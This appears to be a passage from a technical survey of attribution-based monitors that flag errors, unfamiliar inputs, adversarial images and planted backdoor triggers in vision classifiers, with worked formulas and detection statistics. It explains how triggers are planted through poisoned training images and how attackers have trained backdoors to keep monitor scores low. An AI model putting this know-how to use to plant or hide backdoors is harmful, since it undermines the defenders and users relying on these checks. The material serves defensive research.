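A monitor can also learn from examples what the maps of correct decisions look like. Floreale, Baraldi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated processing of eXplainable Artificial Intelligence outputs in deep learning models*, did this for insulators, the stacks of disc-shaped shells that keep the current in a power line from reaching the pylon. They cropped each shell from drone photographs into its own picture. The dataset has 13,336 healthy shells, 2,564 with marks from a flashover (an electric arc across the surface) and 1,204 broken ones. Each shell fills most of its picture, so the maps are easier to compare than those of ordinary photographs.

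Two convolutional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3 Small, learned to classify the shells and were right about 91% of the time. For each prediction, software computes a Grad-CAM map $y$ for the predicted class. A second network $\varphi$ then turns the map into ten numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Every fault class has its own $\varphi$ and its own centre $c$. Training minimises

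$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{correct}} \lVert\varphi(y)-c\rVert^2 \;+\; \eta\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{\lVert\varphi(y)-c\rVert^2}\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of maps. The first sum pulls the maps of correct decisions towards the centre. The second pushes the maps of wrong ones away, because a wrong map costs $2\eta$ at a squared distance of 0.5 but only $\eta/4$ at a squared distance of 4. Wrong decisions are rare, so the researchers set $\eta$ to 10 or 100 to give them more weight. The technique is called Deep SAD, for deep semi-supervised anomaly detection. In service, the monitor raises an alarm if a map's point lies too far from the centre, and a maintenance worker checks the picture.

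Floreale and colleagues treat correct decisions as unlabelled rather than normal, because some may rest on the wrong evidence. But the formula still pulls all of them towards the centre, so a common shortcut would fall within the normal range, as with the tagged horses.

To set the threshold, the researchers maximised a combination of precision $P$ and recall $R$ on separate validation images:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

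They chose $\beta = 0.1$, which strongly favours precision and so keeps the number of reviews small. For example, one test group contained 49 pictures that EfficientNet had labelled "flashover", 16 of them wrongly. Of the 35 maps closest to the centre, 20% belonged to wrong decisions, compared with all of those in the most distant group. With a threshold of 1.9, the monitor caught 3 of the 16 errors and raised no false alarms, so $F_{0.1}$ is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.2, it caught 10 errors but raised 10 false alarms, so $F_{0.1}$ is 0.50. If precision and recall counted equally ($\beta = 1$), the lower threshold would score higher, at 0.56 against 0.32.

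The researchers repeated the test on five different splits of the data. On average, the results were:

| Classifier and predicted fault | Wrong among all such predictions | Share sent for review | Wrong among those reviewed | Errors caught | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, flashover | 23% | 19% | 48% | 33% | 8.5 points |
| EfficientNet, broken | 13% | 11% | 56% | 24% | 6.4 points |
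| MobileNet, flashover | 16% | 15% | 64% | 33% | 9.9 points |
| MobileNet, broken | 18% | 15% | 60% | 44% | 7.3 points |

So distance from the centre does help detect errors. Workers would review about 15% of these pictures instead of all of them, and accuracy would rise by about 8 points if they corrected every error they saw. But the monitor would still miss more than half of the errors. The results also varied widely between splits because each test group was small. For EfficientNet's flashover predictions, the standard deviation of the share sent for review was 21 points, larger than the average.

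The experiments tested the monitor only on images that the classifier, EfficientNet, had marked as faulty. EfficientNet recognised 74% of the flashover shells and 82% of the broken ones, and any damaged shell that it called healthy went unchecked by the monitor. Calling a damaged shell healthy is probably the most dangerous error for a power company. The reported saving in manual work also covers only the images marked as faulty.

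One alarm did reveal wrong evidence. EfficientNet had correctly reported a flashover, but its map highlighted an identification tag printed on the shell, while glare almost hid the actual damage. The map was far from the centre, as it should be. The map for another correct decision was also far from the centre, but only because Grad-CAM had highlighted nearly the whole picture. When a stain on a healthy shell resembled flashover damage, the map looked normal and the monitor missed the error. These are single cases, so they do not give a detection rate for shortcuts.

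As a comparison, the researchers tested each map's faithfulness. They hid a random fifth of the picture 10,000 times and checked whether the model's output changed most when highly scored areas were hidden. This method had a lower average $F_1$ than the monitor in all four cases, and in one it would have sent 92% of the pictures for review. The researchers did not compare the monitor with the classifier's own confidence. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a map-based score on X-rays and found that it added almost nothing beyond the classifier's confidence.

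The extra network takes only about 0.4 seconds per picture on a laptop processor, but it must be trained on known errors. The MISA monitor needs only clean images for training, though it is designed to detect planted triggers.

### Prototypes of feature contributions

The prototypes of Dreyer and colleagues avoid the problem of position differently. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), uses LRP to compute the contributions of a hidden layer's neurons or channels and sums them over all positions. This gives a vector $\nu$ with one entry for each "concept", such as red colour or water in the flamingo picture, and the vector no longer depends on where the flamingo stands.

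For every class $k$, PCX collects these vectors from the training images and fits a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of several bell-shaped clusters:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i^k,\,\Sigma_i^k)$$

The weight $\lambda_i^k$ is the share of the class that belongs to cluster $i$. The cluster's mean $\mu_i^k$ is a prototype, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_i^k$ describes how far contributions usually deviate from the mean and which of them vary together. For a new image, the monitor computes the log-likelihood $L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu)$ under the predicted class and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold. The difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$ then shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual.

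Suppose a flamingo class has one cluster and two concepts. Red contributes 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and water contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05. In a new picture, both contribute 0.4. Each differs from its average by 0.2, which is two standard deviations for red and four for water. If the concepts vary independently, the log-likelihood is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10 lower than at the centre of the cluster, and most of the drop comes from water.

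The contributions are more informative than the activations LRP computes them from. In the test with related animal classes, PCX had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.83, while the same model fitted to activations reached only 0.54 to 0.61. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is good evidence that attribution itself helps to tell which class a decision resembles. A neuron may respond strongly to something in the picture that is irrelevant to the predicted class, and LRP filters much of that out.

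PCX also did well at detecting unfamiliar inputs for networks that identify 200 bird species. The monitors had to tell birds from rooms, landscapes, textures and ImageNet pictures without birds. PCX had an average AUROC of 0.980, against 0.920 for the confidence baseline and 0.808 for a Mahalanobis score, which measures distance in the activations, adjusted for their covariance. But on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, was slightly better than PCX on average.

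Estimating a full covariance matrix is difficult when data are scarce, because the estimates become unstable. VGG-16, one of the networks in the study, has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, many more than the number of training images in a class. Engineers could instead measure only the distance to the nearest prototype, which still reached 0.971 on the birds.

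Detectors can tell a bird from a living room fairly easily, but small changes to otherwise familiar images are harder to detect. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 detectors, including PCX and GAIA-A, on images with foreign objects such as ink marks on skin, metal nuts and pills. For chest X-rays, the objects were added squares that covered 1% of the picture. Most detectors did markedly worse when the object's colour differed from that of the region the model relies on. For reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. Recolouring the same objects confirmed that colour was the cause.

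Detectors that use hidden features lost more on average than those that use the model's output or penultimate layer. PCX belongs to the first group, and Anthony and colleagues place GAIA-A in the second. Their explanation for the difference is that a change of colour moves the hidden features mainly in directions that already vary a lot, and a Mahalanobis score gives those directions little weight. PCX's covariance matrix weights contributions in the same way, which is why red counted for less than water in the flamingo example. Methods that learn how much variation is normal therefore tend to miss abnormal changes that resemble it.

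### Comparing concepts through a vision-language model

The concepts in PCX have no names until a person looks at examples and guesses what a neuron responds to. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) start from named concepts. They studied a ResNet-18 network that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as truck, ship and deer, with 96.7% accuracy. Its encoder turns an image into an embedding of 512 numbers, and its single-layer head turns the embedding into class scores.

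To interpret the embedding, the researchers used CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP can therefore measure how well a picture matches any word. CLIP's text matching does not work directly on another network's embeddings, so they fitted a translation $r(z) = Mz + d$, choosing the matrix $M$ and the vector $d$ to bring ResNet's translated embeddings as close as possible to CLIP's embeddings of the same pictures.

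Hu and colleagues then took 18 concepts, such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears". For each ordered pair, software checks whether the translated embedding is more similar to the first concept than to the second. For a truck, one would expect it to be more similar to "wheels" than to "ears". The 324 results form a grid, which they call a semantic heatmap. All the results follow from 18 similarity values, so the grid is in effect a ranking of the concepts.

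A semantic heatmap describes what the encoder has represented, not what the head used to choose a class, so it is not strictly an attribution map. It is suited instead to finding which part of the network is at fault. Engineers take a labelled image that ResNet gets wrong and CLIP gets right, and give ResNet's translated embedding to CLIP's own classifier. If the answer is now correct, the embedding contained the necessary information and ResNet's head misused it. Otherwise, the encoder is probably at fault.

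ResNet misclassified 163 of the 5,000 test images, and CLIP classified 145 of those correctly. The procedure assigned 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. To check the procedure, the researchers deliberately damaged the network. When they scrambled the weights of a few neurons throughout the encoder, it assigned 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it assigned 101 to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one late block of the encoder, it assigned 1,183 errors to the encoder and wrongly assigned 3,064 to the head. The method can apparently recognise widespread damage but not locate a fault precisely, perhaps partly because the translation is imperfect.

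The grids can also suggest what went wrong. For trucks with an encoder error, many comparisons involving "wheels" or "text" differed from those for correctly classified trucks. An engineer could look for more training pictures with these features.

The monitor stores two summaries for each class the model can output, one from correct decisions and one from incorrect ones. Each summary lists the comparisons that hold in at least 60% of those decisions. The monitor measures how much a new image's grid overlaps with each summary using intersection over union, which is the number of comparisons that hold in both divided by the number that hold in at least one. It raises an alarm if the overlap with the incorrect summary is greater. Suppose three comparisons hold for a new image. If the correct summary lists two of these and one other, the overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. If the incorrect summary lists only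 those same two, the overlap is 2/3 = 0.67, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Hu and colleagues put the detection accuracy at about 80% for both misclassified and attacked images, but their detailed results do not support this for misclassified images. Overall, the monitor caught only 16.3% of them and accepted 95.1% of correct decisions. The test contained roughly 41 errors and 1,209 correct decisions, so the monitor raised about 7 correct alarms and 59 false ones. The catch rates for single classes range from 50% to 100%. These cannot average 16.3%, so the total must have been calculated differently. Each class rate is also based on only about four errors. In the horse class, the monitor caught half of the errors but rejected 92% of the correct decisions.

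The researchers blame the shortage of misclassified images from which to build the summaries. Another likely reason is that in more than half of the errors they could locate, the head misclassified a good embedding, and the grid looks normal in such cases.

The monitor is better suited to attacks that change the pixels slightly, because they mostly disturb the encoder. One such attack, PGD, adjusts an image step by step to mislead the model. When each pixel value could change by up to 8/255 of its range, the network's accuracy fell to zero, and the procedure assigned 93% of the errors to the encoder. The monitor caught 68% of these images and accepted 79% of the unaltered ones. For two other attacks, it caught 68% and 74% and accepted about 95% of unaltered images. It caught under 10% of the images altered by a weaker version of PGD. Those misses matter less, because the network was still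 96% accurate. In all these tests, the stored summaries came from images altered by the same attack, so the monitor might catch fewer images from an unanticipated attack.

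## Detecting planted triggers and manipulated images

Defenders rarely have examples of the attack they will face, so a monitor for manipulated images has to detect something that every successful attack needs. For a backdoor trigger, that is control over the model's output. An attacker adds a pattern to some training images and labels them with a chosen class. The trained model works normally on clean images but outputs the chosen class when the pattern appears. In an example from Kiourti and colleagues, a small yellow square makes a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The model classifies 89% of clean images correctly and assigns 90% of triggered images to the attacker's class, a share called the attack success rate.

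### Why a trigger stands out

A trigger has to work on almost any picture, so it must outweigh whatever else the picture contains. Suppose the logit for "speed limit" is 1 for a clean stop sign and 9 once the trigger square is added. Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference between the image's logit and the baseline's, so with the same baseline they sum to 8 more for the triggered image. Only the square has changed, so most of that increase should fall on it.

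*Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect a similar concentration inside the network. An attacker wants the trigger to work despite noise and changes in lighting. Suppose these disturbances can shift the activation of each neuron in the last hidden layer by up to $\delta$. When the model trains on triggered images with these disturbances, a positive weight from neuron $i$ to the attacker's class changes in proportion to $z_i - \delta$, where $z_i$ is the neuron's response to the trigger. With $\delta = 0.3$, a neuron that responds with 0.8 gains weight and one that responds with 0.2 loses it. After many steps, the model relies on a few neurons to recognize the trigger. The proof covers only the last layer, and the paper uses the result to test whole models before deployment, not single images.

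Even if attribution is concentrated in a few neurons, it may not be concentrated in a few pixels. For example, a faint pattern spread over the whole image might stand out only in a later layer.

### MISA in three stages

The MISA monitor, from 2021, first computes an attribution map for the predicted class, over either the pixels or the outputs of an inner layer. Kiourti and colleagues defined the method with Integrated Gradients but ran their experiments with DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing credit backwards through the network.

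In the second stage, a one-class support vector machine (SVM) decides whether the map is an outlier. It learns a boundary around the maps of about 8,000 to 10,000 clean images. The setting $\nu$ limits the share of these maps that may fall outside the boundary. The researchers set it to 0.7 because lower values let more triggers through. In testing, the SVM alone flagged at least 98.8% of triggered images, but it also flagged about 70% of clean ones, which is too many for it to be usable as an alarm on its own. The 70% mostly follows from the setting, so it does not measure how much clean maps vary.

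The attributions help with detection. An SVM trained on last-layer activations instead of attributions caught only 63 to 76% of triggered images and flagged 70 to 100% of clean ones. Dreyer and colleagues' prototypes also worked better with contributions than with activations.

The third stage tests whether the suspicious features can control the output:

1. Software keeps the features whose attribution is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. If the scores average 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.03, it keeps everything above 0.07.
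2. It inserts these features into 100 clean images that do not belong to the predicted class.
3. It counts how many of the 100 now receive that class, and raises an alarm if at least half do.

If the pixels give no alarm, the monitor repeats the procedure at the next layer, and so on through the network.

Most of MISA's detection ability comes from this last stage. On 23 traffic-sign models, skipping the SVM and testing every image this way caught 99.4% of triggers with 19.1% false alarms, while the full method caught 97.8% with 12.7% false alarms. MISA's success is therefore only weak evidence that normal decisions have attribution maps within a limited range, and much better evidence that a trigger keeps its effect when moved to other pictures. Some clean features have that effect too, which probably explains many of the false alarms. For example, the most important pixels of an ordinary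 stop sign may well make a model classify other signs as stop signs.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the method on 409 models with backdoors, which classified digits, clothes, everyday objects or German traffic signs. The AUROC over all of them was 0.96. The type of trigger mattered a lot when the monitor looked only at pixels:

| Trigger | Caught at the input layer | Caught at inner layers |
|---|---|---|
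| 3 by 3 pixel patch | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| 8 by 8 pixel patch | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 68.1% | 89.1% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0% | 98.8% |

A smooth trigger changes every pixel a little, so cutting out the few pixels with the highest scores does not recover it. Some inner layers reveal it, but in the traffic-sign models, one late layer caught under 1% of triggers of any type. Using inner layers also causes more false alarms. On models without a backdoor, the monitor flagged 2.8% of images at the input layer and 14.7% at inner layers, so a single alarm does not show that a model has a backdoor.

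MISA took between 93 and 290 milliseconds per image, about 91 times as long as the prediction. Even on these small networks, it was too slow to check every frame of ordinary video. STRIP, an older method that doesn't use attributions, took only 1.32 times as long as a prediction. It lays the incoming image over clean ones and checks whether the predicted class stays unusually stable. On the everyday objects of CIFAR-10, STRIP caught 87.8% of triggers with 3.0% false alarms, while MISA caught 98.6% with 15.0% false alarms. On traffic signs, STRIP caught only 26.2%, often because the overlay destroyed the trigger.

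### When triggers are rare

The CIFAR-10 result looks strong until one asks how many alarms would be real. Suppose one image in 1,000 carries a trigger. Among 100,000 images, 100 have one and 99,900 do not. MISA would catch 98.6 of the 100 on average, and would also flag 15% of the clean images, which is 14,985. The share of real alarms is

$$\frac{98.6}{98.6 + 14{,}985} \approx 0.65\%$$

or about one alarm in 153. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

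The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, and most systems may never receive an image with a trigger, but they would still produce false alarms. People would have to review 15% of all images, or the system would automatically reject 15% of the normal ones. Because MISA outputs the extracted pattern with each alarm, engineers could prioritize patterns that recur. This might help with a trigger that an attacker uses often, but not with one that appears once.

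### SentiNet and Februus

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) pasted suspicious regions onto other images before MISA did. It used Grad-CAM to find the region, keeping every part of the map above 15% of its maximum. The region often includes the real object as well as the trigger. In a face recognition model, it may cover both the face and a planted mark. SentiNet therefore also computes maps for other classes that parts of the image suggest, and subtracts them.

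The method then pastes the region onto clean images and counts how many the model assigns to the suspicious class. A large region can change predictions by covering the object underneath, so SentiNet repeats the test with noise in place of the region's content. If the model's confidence stays high with the noise but the original content changes the class, the content is responsible. A small classifier, fitted only to clean examples, combines the two measurements. On average, SentiNet recognised 96.2% of attacks and 95.4% of clean images.

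SentiNet also works on adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that fool a model nobody has tampered with. Attackers compute these patches to work on many pictures, so the pasting test detects them as it does triggers. However, SentiNet relies on the attack occupying one compact region, which a filter or smooth pattern does not. The coarseness of Grad-CAM is another limitation. When Kiourti and colleagues used Grad-CAM to extract a square trigger from traffic signs, they caught 70.7% of triggered images, compared with 100% using MISA.

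*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses the same kind of map to repair images rather than flag them, because a self-driving car has to act on a traffic sign even if the sign looks suspicious. It removes the most influential region of every image and fills the hole with an image-generating network before the model classifies the result. Attack success fell from 100% to nearly zero on four datasets. The filling is essential because removing the region alone could reduce the model's performance by as much as 10%. One could turn Februus into a detector by checking whether the class changes after the repair, but it would still depend on Grad-CAM finding the trigger.

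### Vision transformers

Grad-CAM does not always find a planted trigger. In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022) planted triggers in transformers and convolutional networks, using an attack that keeps the trigger invisible in the training images. They then covered the highest point of each attribution map with a black square the size of the trigger. This reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 16.4% for ViT-Base, a standard transformer. The rate rose slightly for the convolutional ResNet-50, from 34.8% to 37.2%, because the map had highlighted something other than the trigger.

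The maps for the convolutional networks came from Grad-CAM and a similar method, while those for the transformers came from a version of attention rollout. This difference in method might explain part of the contrast. But *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) used plain gradient maps for both kinds of network and found a similar contrast with adversarial patches. In DeiT, a transformer, the map shifted towards the patch, while the maps of a ResNet stayed much the same. The architecture therefore probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, since SentiNet detected other triggers and patches in convolutional networks.

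Many attacks, such as adversarial perturbations, work without a patch. A perturbation makes small changes to pixels across one particular image, so there is no reusable region to paste elsewhere. *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers for Trustworthy Edge Computing* (2025) proposes detecting such images by "attention deviation", a shift in the model's Grad-CAM map.

An attack can shift the attribution map only slightly. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) compared the attention-rollout maps of DeiT-S before and after three attacks, and found an average correlation of 0.87 to 0.92. The attacks were faint, typically changing the image by less than one brightness level out of 255, and stronger ones might move the map further. But a monitor in service has no original image to compare with the attacked one.

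*ViTGuard* (2024) solves this by reconstructing the incoming image as a substitute for the original. It computes rollout maps for the incoming image and the reconstruction, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The reconstruction should preserve the content of a normal image but disturb a finely tuned perturbation. Rollout gives a different map at every layer, so *ViTGuard* picks the layer that best detects one simple, well-known attack and uses that layer to detect all the others. This requires some attacked images, but not examples of every attack.

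Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, look for backdoor triggers in the raw attention weights, which the transformer already computes. Each layer has several attention heads, which normally attend to different parts of the image. A conspicuous trigger patch makes nearly all of them attend to the same spot. A faint pattern over the whole image makes some heads concentrate on a few image patches while others spread their attention widely. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, likewise found that transformers process fixed trigger patches differently from stealthy, spread-out triggers.

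DetectViT has one score for each effect. Let $a^{(\ell,h)}$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the image patches from the token used for classification, scaled to sum to one:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_\ell\, \operatorname*{mean}_{h<h'}\, \cos\big(a^{(\ell,h)}, a^{(\ell,h')}\big), \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_\ell\, \operatorname{Var}_h\, \mathcal{H}\big(a^{(\ell,h)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, which is low for concentrated attention and high for diffuse attention. For example, if two heads attend to three patches with weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.26 and both entropies are 0.64, so the variance of the entropies is zero. If a trigger in the second patch changes both heads' weights to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the similarity rises to 1. If instead one head stays concentrated and the other spreads its attention evenly, the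 entropies are 0.64 and 1.10, and their variance rises to 0.05.

Neither score refers to a class, so these are not attribution maps in the strict sense, but this also lets the monitor work on models that write captions. The threshold for each score is the score's mean plus three standard deviations, computed on 128 images that are presumably clean but need not resemble the model's usual inputs. The monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

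On four attacks, DetectViT caught between 90.8% and 100% of triggered images, with false-alarm rates between 0.17% and 5.9%. The lowest rate came from BadCLIP, an attack on the vision-language model CLIP. Detection took 12 to 23 milliseconds per image, most of it for the ordinary forward pass. If one image in 1,000 had a trigger, these results and the earlier ones would mean:

| Monitor and test | Triggers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
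|---|---|---|---|
| MISA, CIFAR-10 | 98.6% | 15.0% | 0.65% |
| STRIP, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| SentiNet, average | 96.2% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| DetectViT, TrojViT attack on an image classifier | 90.8% | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| DetectViT, BadCLIP, thresholds set on nature photographs | 100% | 0.17% | 37% |
| DetectViT, BadCLIP, thresholds set on food photographs | 100% | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The models and attacks differ, so the table does not rank the methods, but the last two rows are directly comparable. The detection rate hardly depends on the choice of calibration images, which supports Huang and colleagues' description of their method as robust to that choice. However, the share of alarms that are real falls from one in three to about one in 86 when the calibration images show food. Engineers should therefore set the thresholds on clean images from the system's own inputs if they can.

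Attackers who know about a monitor may try to avoid it. Huang and colleagues simulated this by training the backdoors to keep the monitor's scores low. Two of the four attacks then escaped almost all detection, but they worked on only 11 to 35% of images, down from at least 99%. A trigger that works one time in three and is rarely detected can still do harm, so the researchers go too far in concluding that an attacker cannot suppress the signals without destroying the attack. For SentiNet, Chou and colleagues found that making a region inconspicuous enough to escape detection also stopped it from working on most images. Kiourti and colleagues expect the same of MISA but did not test it. Attackers can sometimes manipulate the explanations themselves.

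### Can any trusted example account for this prediction?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) attributes a prediction to other images instead of to pixels. The defender has a set of trusted images that the model processes normally. If the model classifies a new image as an aeroplane because of its wings, the prediction should depend on much the same weights as predictions for trusted images of aeroplanes. A prediction caused by a trigger should depend on the weights in a way that no prediction for a trusted image does.

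To measure this, software changes the model's weights about 2,000 times, keeping them close to their trained values. For each version of the model, it records the loss of each image, which rises as the model becomes less sure of its original prediction. Suppose a trusted image of an aeroplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 under four versions. A clean aeroplane image has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, which rise and fall with those of the trusted image, and the correlation is 0.99. A triggered image with losses of 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 has a correlation of zero. One form of the monitor averages a new image's correlations with the trusted images in each class and takes the highest average. If that average is low, the prediction is suspect.

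The theoretical argument starts from an approximation of the covariance between the losses of two images $z$ and $z'$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big[\ell(z), \ell(z')\big] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^{\top}\,(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z')$$

The gradients $\nabla\ell$ show which weights each loss depends on. $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss on trusted images, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the weights can move. A small change to the weights can spoil predictions on clean images or barely affect them, depending on its direction. A hidden backdoor must mostly use directions that barely affect them, or the model would be less accurate on clean images. If clean and triggered images depended on entirely separate directions, the formula would give zero.

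In practice they overlap. In a tiny network with about 12,500 weights, Keenan and colleagues found that 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) lay in 208 directions for clean images and 1,605 for triggered ones. They acknowledge that the approximation does not strictly hold for real networks, so the case for the method rests mainly on its results.

Those come from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with backdoors. The researchers used seven attacks and four datasets, in 25 combinations, and scored each defence by its defence effectiveness rating:

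$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{fall in attack success} - \text{fall in clean accuracy} + 1\big)$$

Falls in attack success and accuracy are expressed as fractions, and a rise counts as zero. A defence that reduces attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 93% to 88% scores (0.90 − 0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.925. Doing nothing scores 0.5. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the best version that checks images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best competitor, STRIP, averaged 0.83. When all test images were available together, so that triggered images could be identified by their similarity to each other, the average was 0.97.

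This is a clear improvement, but it is hard to judge the false-alarm rate from DER. If an attack originally always succeeds, a DER of 0.93 means that the share of attacks that still work and the share of clean decisions that the monitor spoils add up to 14 percentage points. If triggers were rare, even a false-alarm rate of a few percent would produce more false alarms than real ones. The researchers also chose each detector's threshold to maximize its DER on the test, which nobody can do in deployment.

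When only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned, the average DER fell to 0.63 and the advantage over the best competitor, which averaged 0.59, almost disappeared. Part of the drop may come from how DER is calculated, since it cannot exceed 0.65 for an attack that succeeds only 30% of the time.

The method takes about 120 milliseconds per image on an H100, a powerful graphics processor, compared with 3 for STRIP. Using 250 versions of the weights instead of 2,000 cuts this to about 15 milliseconds and barely worsens detection. These figures are averages over 12,000 images processed together, so an image processed on its own would probably take longer. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using their method only to confirm its alarms.

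In one test, fifty trusted images were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.988, but the defender must trust both the model's answers on those images and how it reaches them. When 5% of the trusted images secretly contained the trigger, the AUROC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. An ordinary shortcut, such as the source tags on the horse pictures, would be harder to exclude from the trusted images than a planted trigger.

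Keenan and colleagues also tried the method on unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, the version that judges images one at a time had an AUROC of 0.865 on similar datasets and 0.904 on very different ones. The confidence baseline did slightly better, at 0.880 and 0.907.

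## Whether attributions tell more than confidence does

An attribution map is worth the extra computation for catching wrong answers only if it improves detection by a monitor that already uses the model's confidence or, if several models are available, how much they disagree. A score based on the map can detect errors much better than chance and still not improve such a monitor.

### What counts as added information

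Suppose a model makes 200 decisions, 100 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. It gets 5 of the high-confidence decisions wrong and 40 of the low-confidence ones. Each decision has an attribution map that is either compact or scattered. The map is scattered for 20% of the high-confidence decisions and 80% of the low-confidence ones, and within each group the rate is the same for right and wrong answers.

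| | Errors among compact maps | Errors among scattered maps |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Low confidence | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All decisions | 12 of 100 (12%) | 33 of 100 (33%) |

Over all 200 decisions, errors are almost three times as common when the map is scattered. But within each level of confidence, the error rate is the same for both kinds of map, so the map adds no information about errors for anyone who already knows the confidence.

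In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) give the general condition. Let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $z$ be the model's logits, and let $A$ be some further measurement. If $A$ is independent of $Z$ once $z$ is known, then

$$P(Z=1 \mid z, A) = P(Z=1 \mid z)$$

and no score that combines $z$ and $A$ can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from $z$ alone. They proved this for measurements of how the logits move when the image changes slightly, but the same argument works for any $A$, including an attribution map.

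To apply the test, researchers can fit one small model that predicts errors from confidence alone and another that also uses the map score, then compare the two on new decisions. Comparing the map score directly with confidence is less informative. A map score that predicts errors better than confidence must contain information that confidence lacks, but even a worse predictor may catch errors that confidence misses, and researchers can only find out by combining the two.

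### Driving: maps against ensembles

A steering network outputs an angle instead of class probabilities, so it has no softmax confidence and a monitor needs a substitute. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) tried attribution maps. They trained PilotNet, a small network that steers from a front camera, on 54,000 images. They then trained a second network of the same design to predict PilotNet's steering error from the attribution map alone. They computed the training maps with a deliberately under-trained PilotNet so that the second network would have enough errors to learn from.

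An error of more than five degrees counted as a failure. When the steering wheel was turned by less than 30 degrees, the map-based predictor caught 42% of failures, while one trained on the camera images caught 18%. Between 30 and 60 degrees they caught 56% and 51%, and in sharper turns both caught 68%. Mohseni and colleagues did not report false alarms, so the map-based predictor may have caught more failures simply because it raised more alarms. The maps also had an advantage because they contain information about PilotNet's internal processing, which camera images do not. An uncertainty score would have been a fairer comparison because it also draws on the network itself, but they did not test one.

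Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, built a monitor that needs no examples of failures. It watched DAVE-2, another small steering network, in a driving simulator. For each frame, ThirdEye computes a map with SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to the image 20 times, takes the gradient each time and averages the results. It then turns the map into a score in one of three ways. With $h_t(p)$ as the attribution of pixel value $p$ in frame $t$, and $N$ as the number of values, these are

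$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p h_t(p)$$

$$\text{change} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \big(h_t(p) - h_{t-1}(p)\big)$$

$$\text{reconstruction error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \big(h_t(p) - \hat h_t(p)\big)^2$$

In the last formula, $\hat h_t$ is the output of an autoencoder, a network that compresses the map to two numbers and rebuilds it. The autoencoder learned only from maps of normal driving, so it should rebuild unusual ones badly.

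The idea behind the change score is that rapidly changing maps may indicate an unreliable model. But as the formula stands, it is just the difference between two successive averages. If all the attribution moved from a lane marking to a tree without changing in total, the score would be zero. (The next step requires positive scores, so the software may treat the signs differently.)

ThirdEye takes the highest score in each window of about one second. It fits a gamma distribution to the scores from normal driving and sets a threshold that 5% of those scores should exceed.

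The researchers collected 349 cases in which the car left the road. About a third happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness. The rest happened in sunshine, with versions of the network that software had deliberately damaged, for example by training them on wrong labels. Using the change score, ThirdEye warned of 98% of the failures three seconds ahead, but only 44% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle, an older monitor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images themselves, warned of 75%, and 27% of its alarms were correct.

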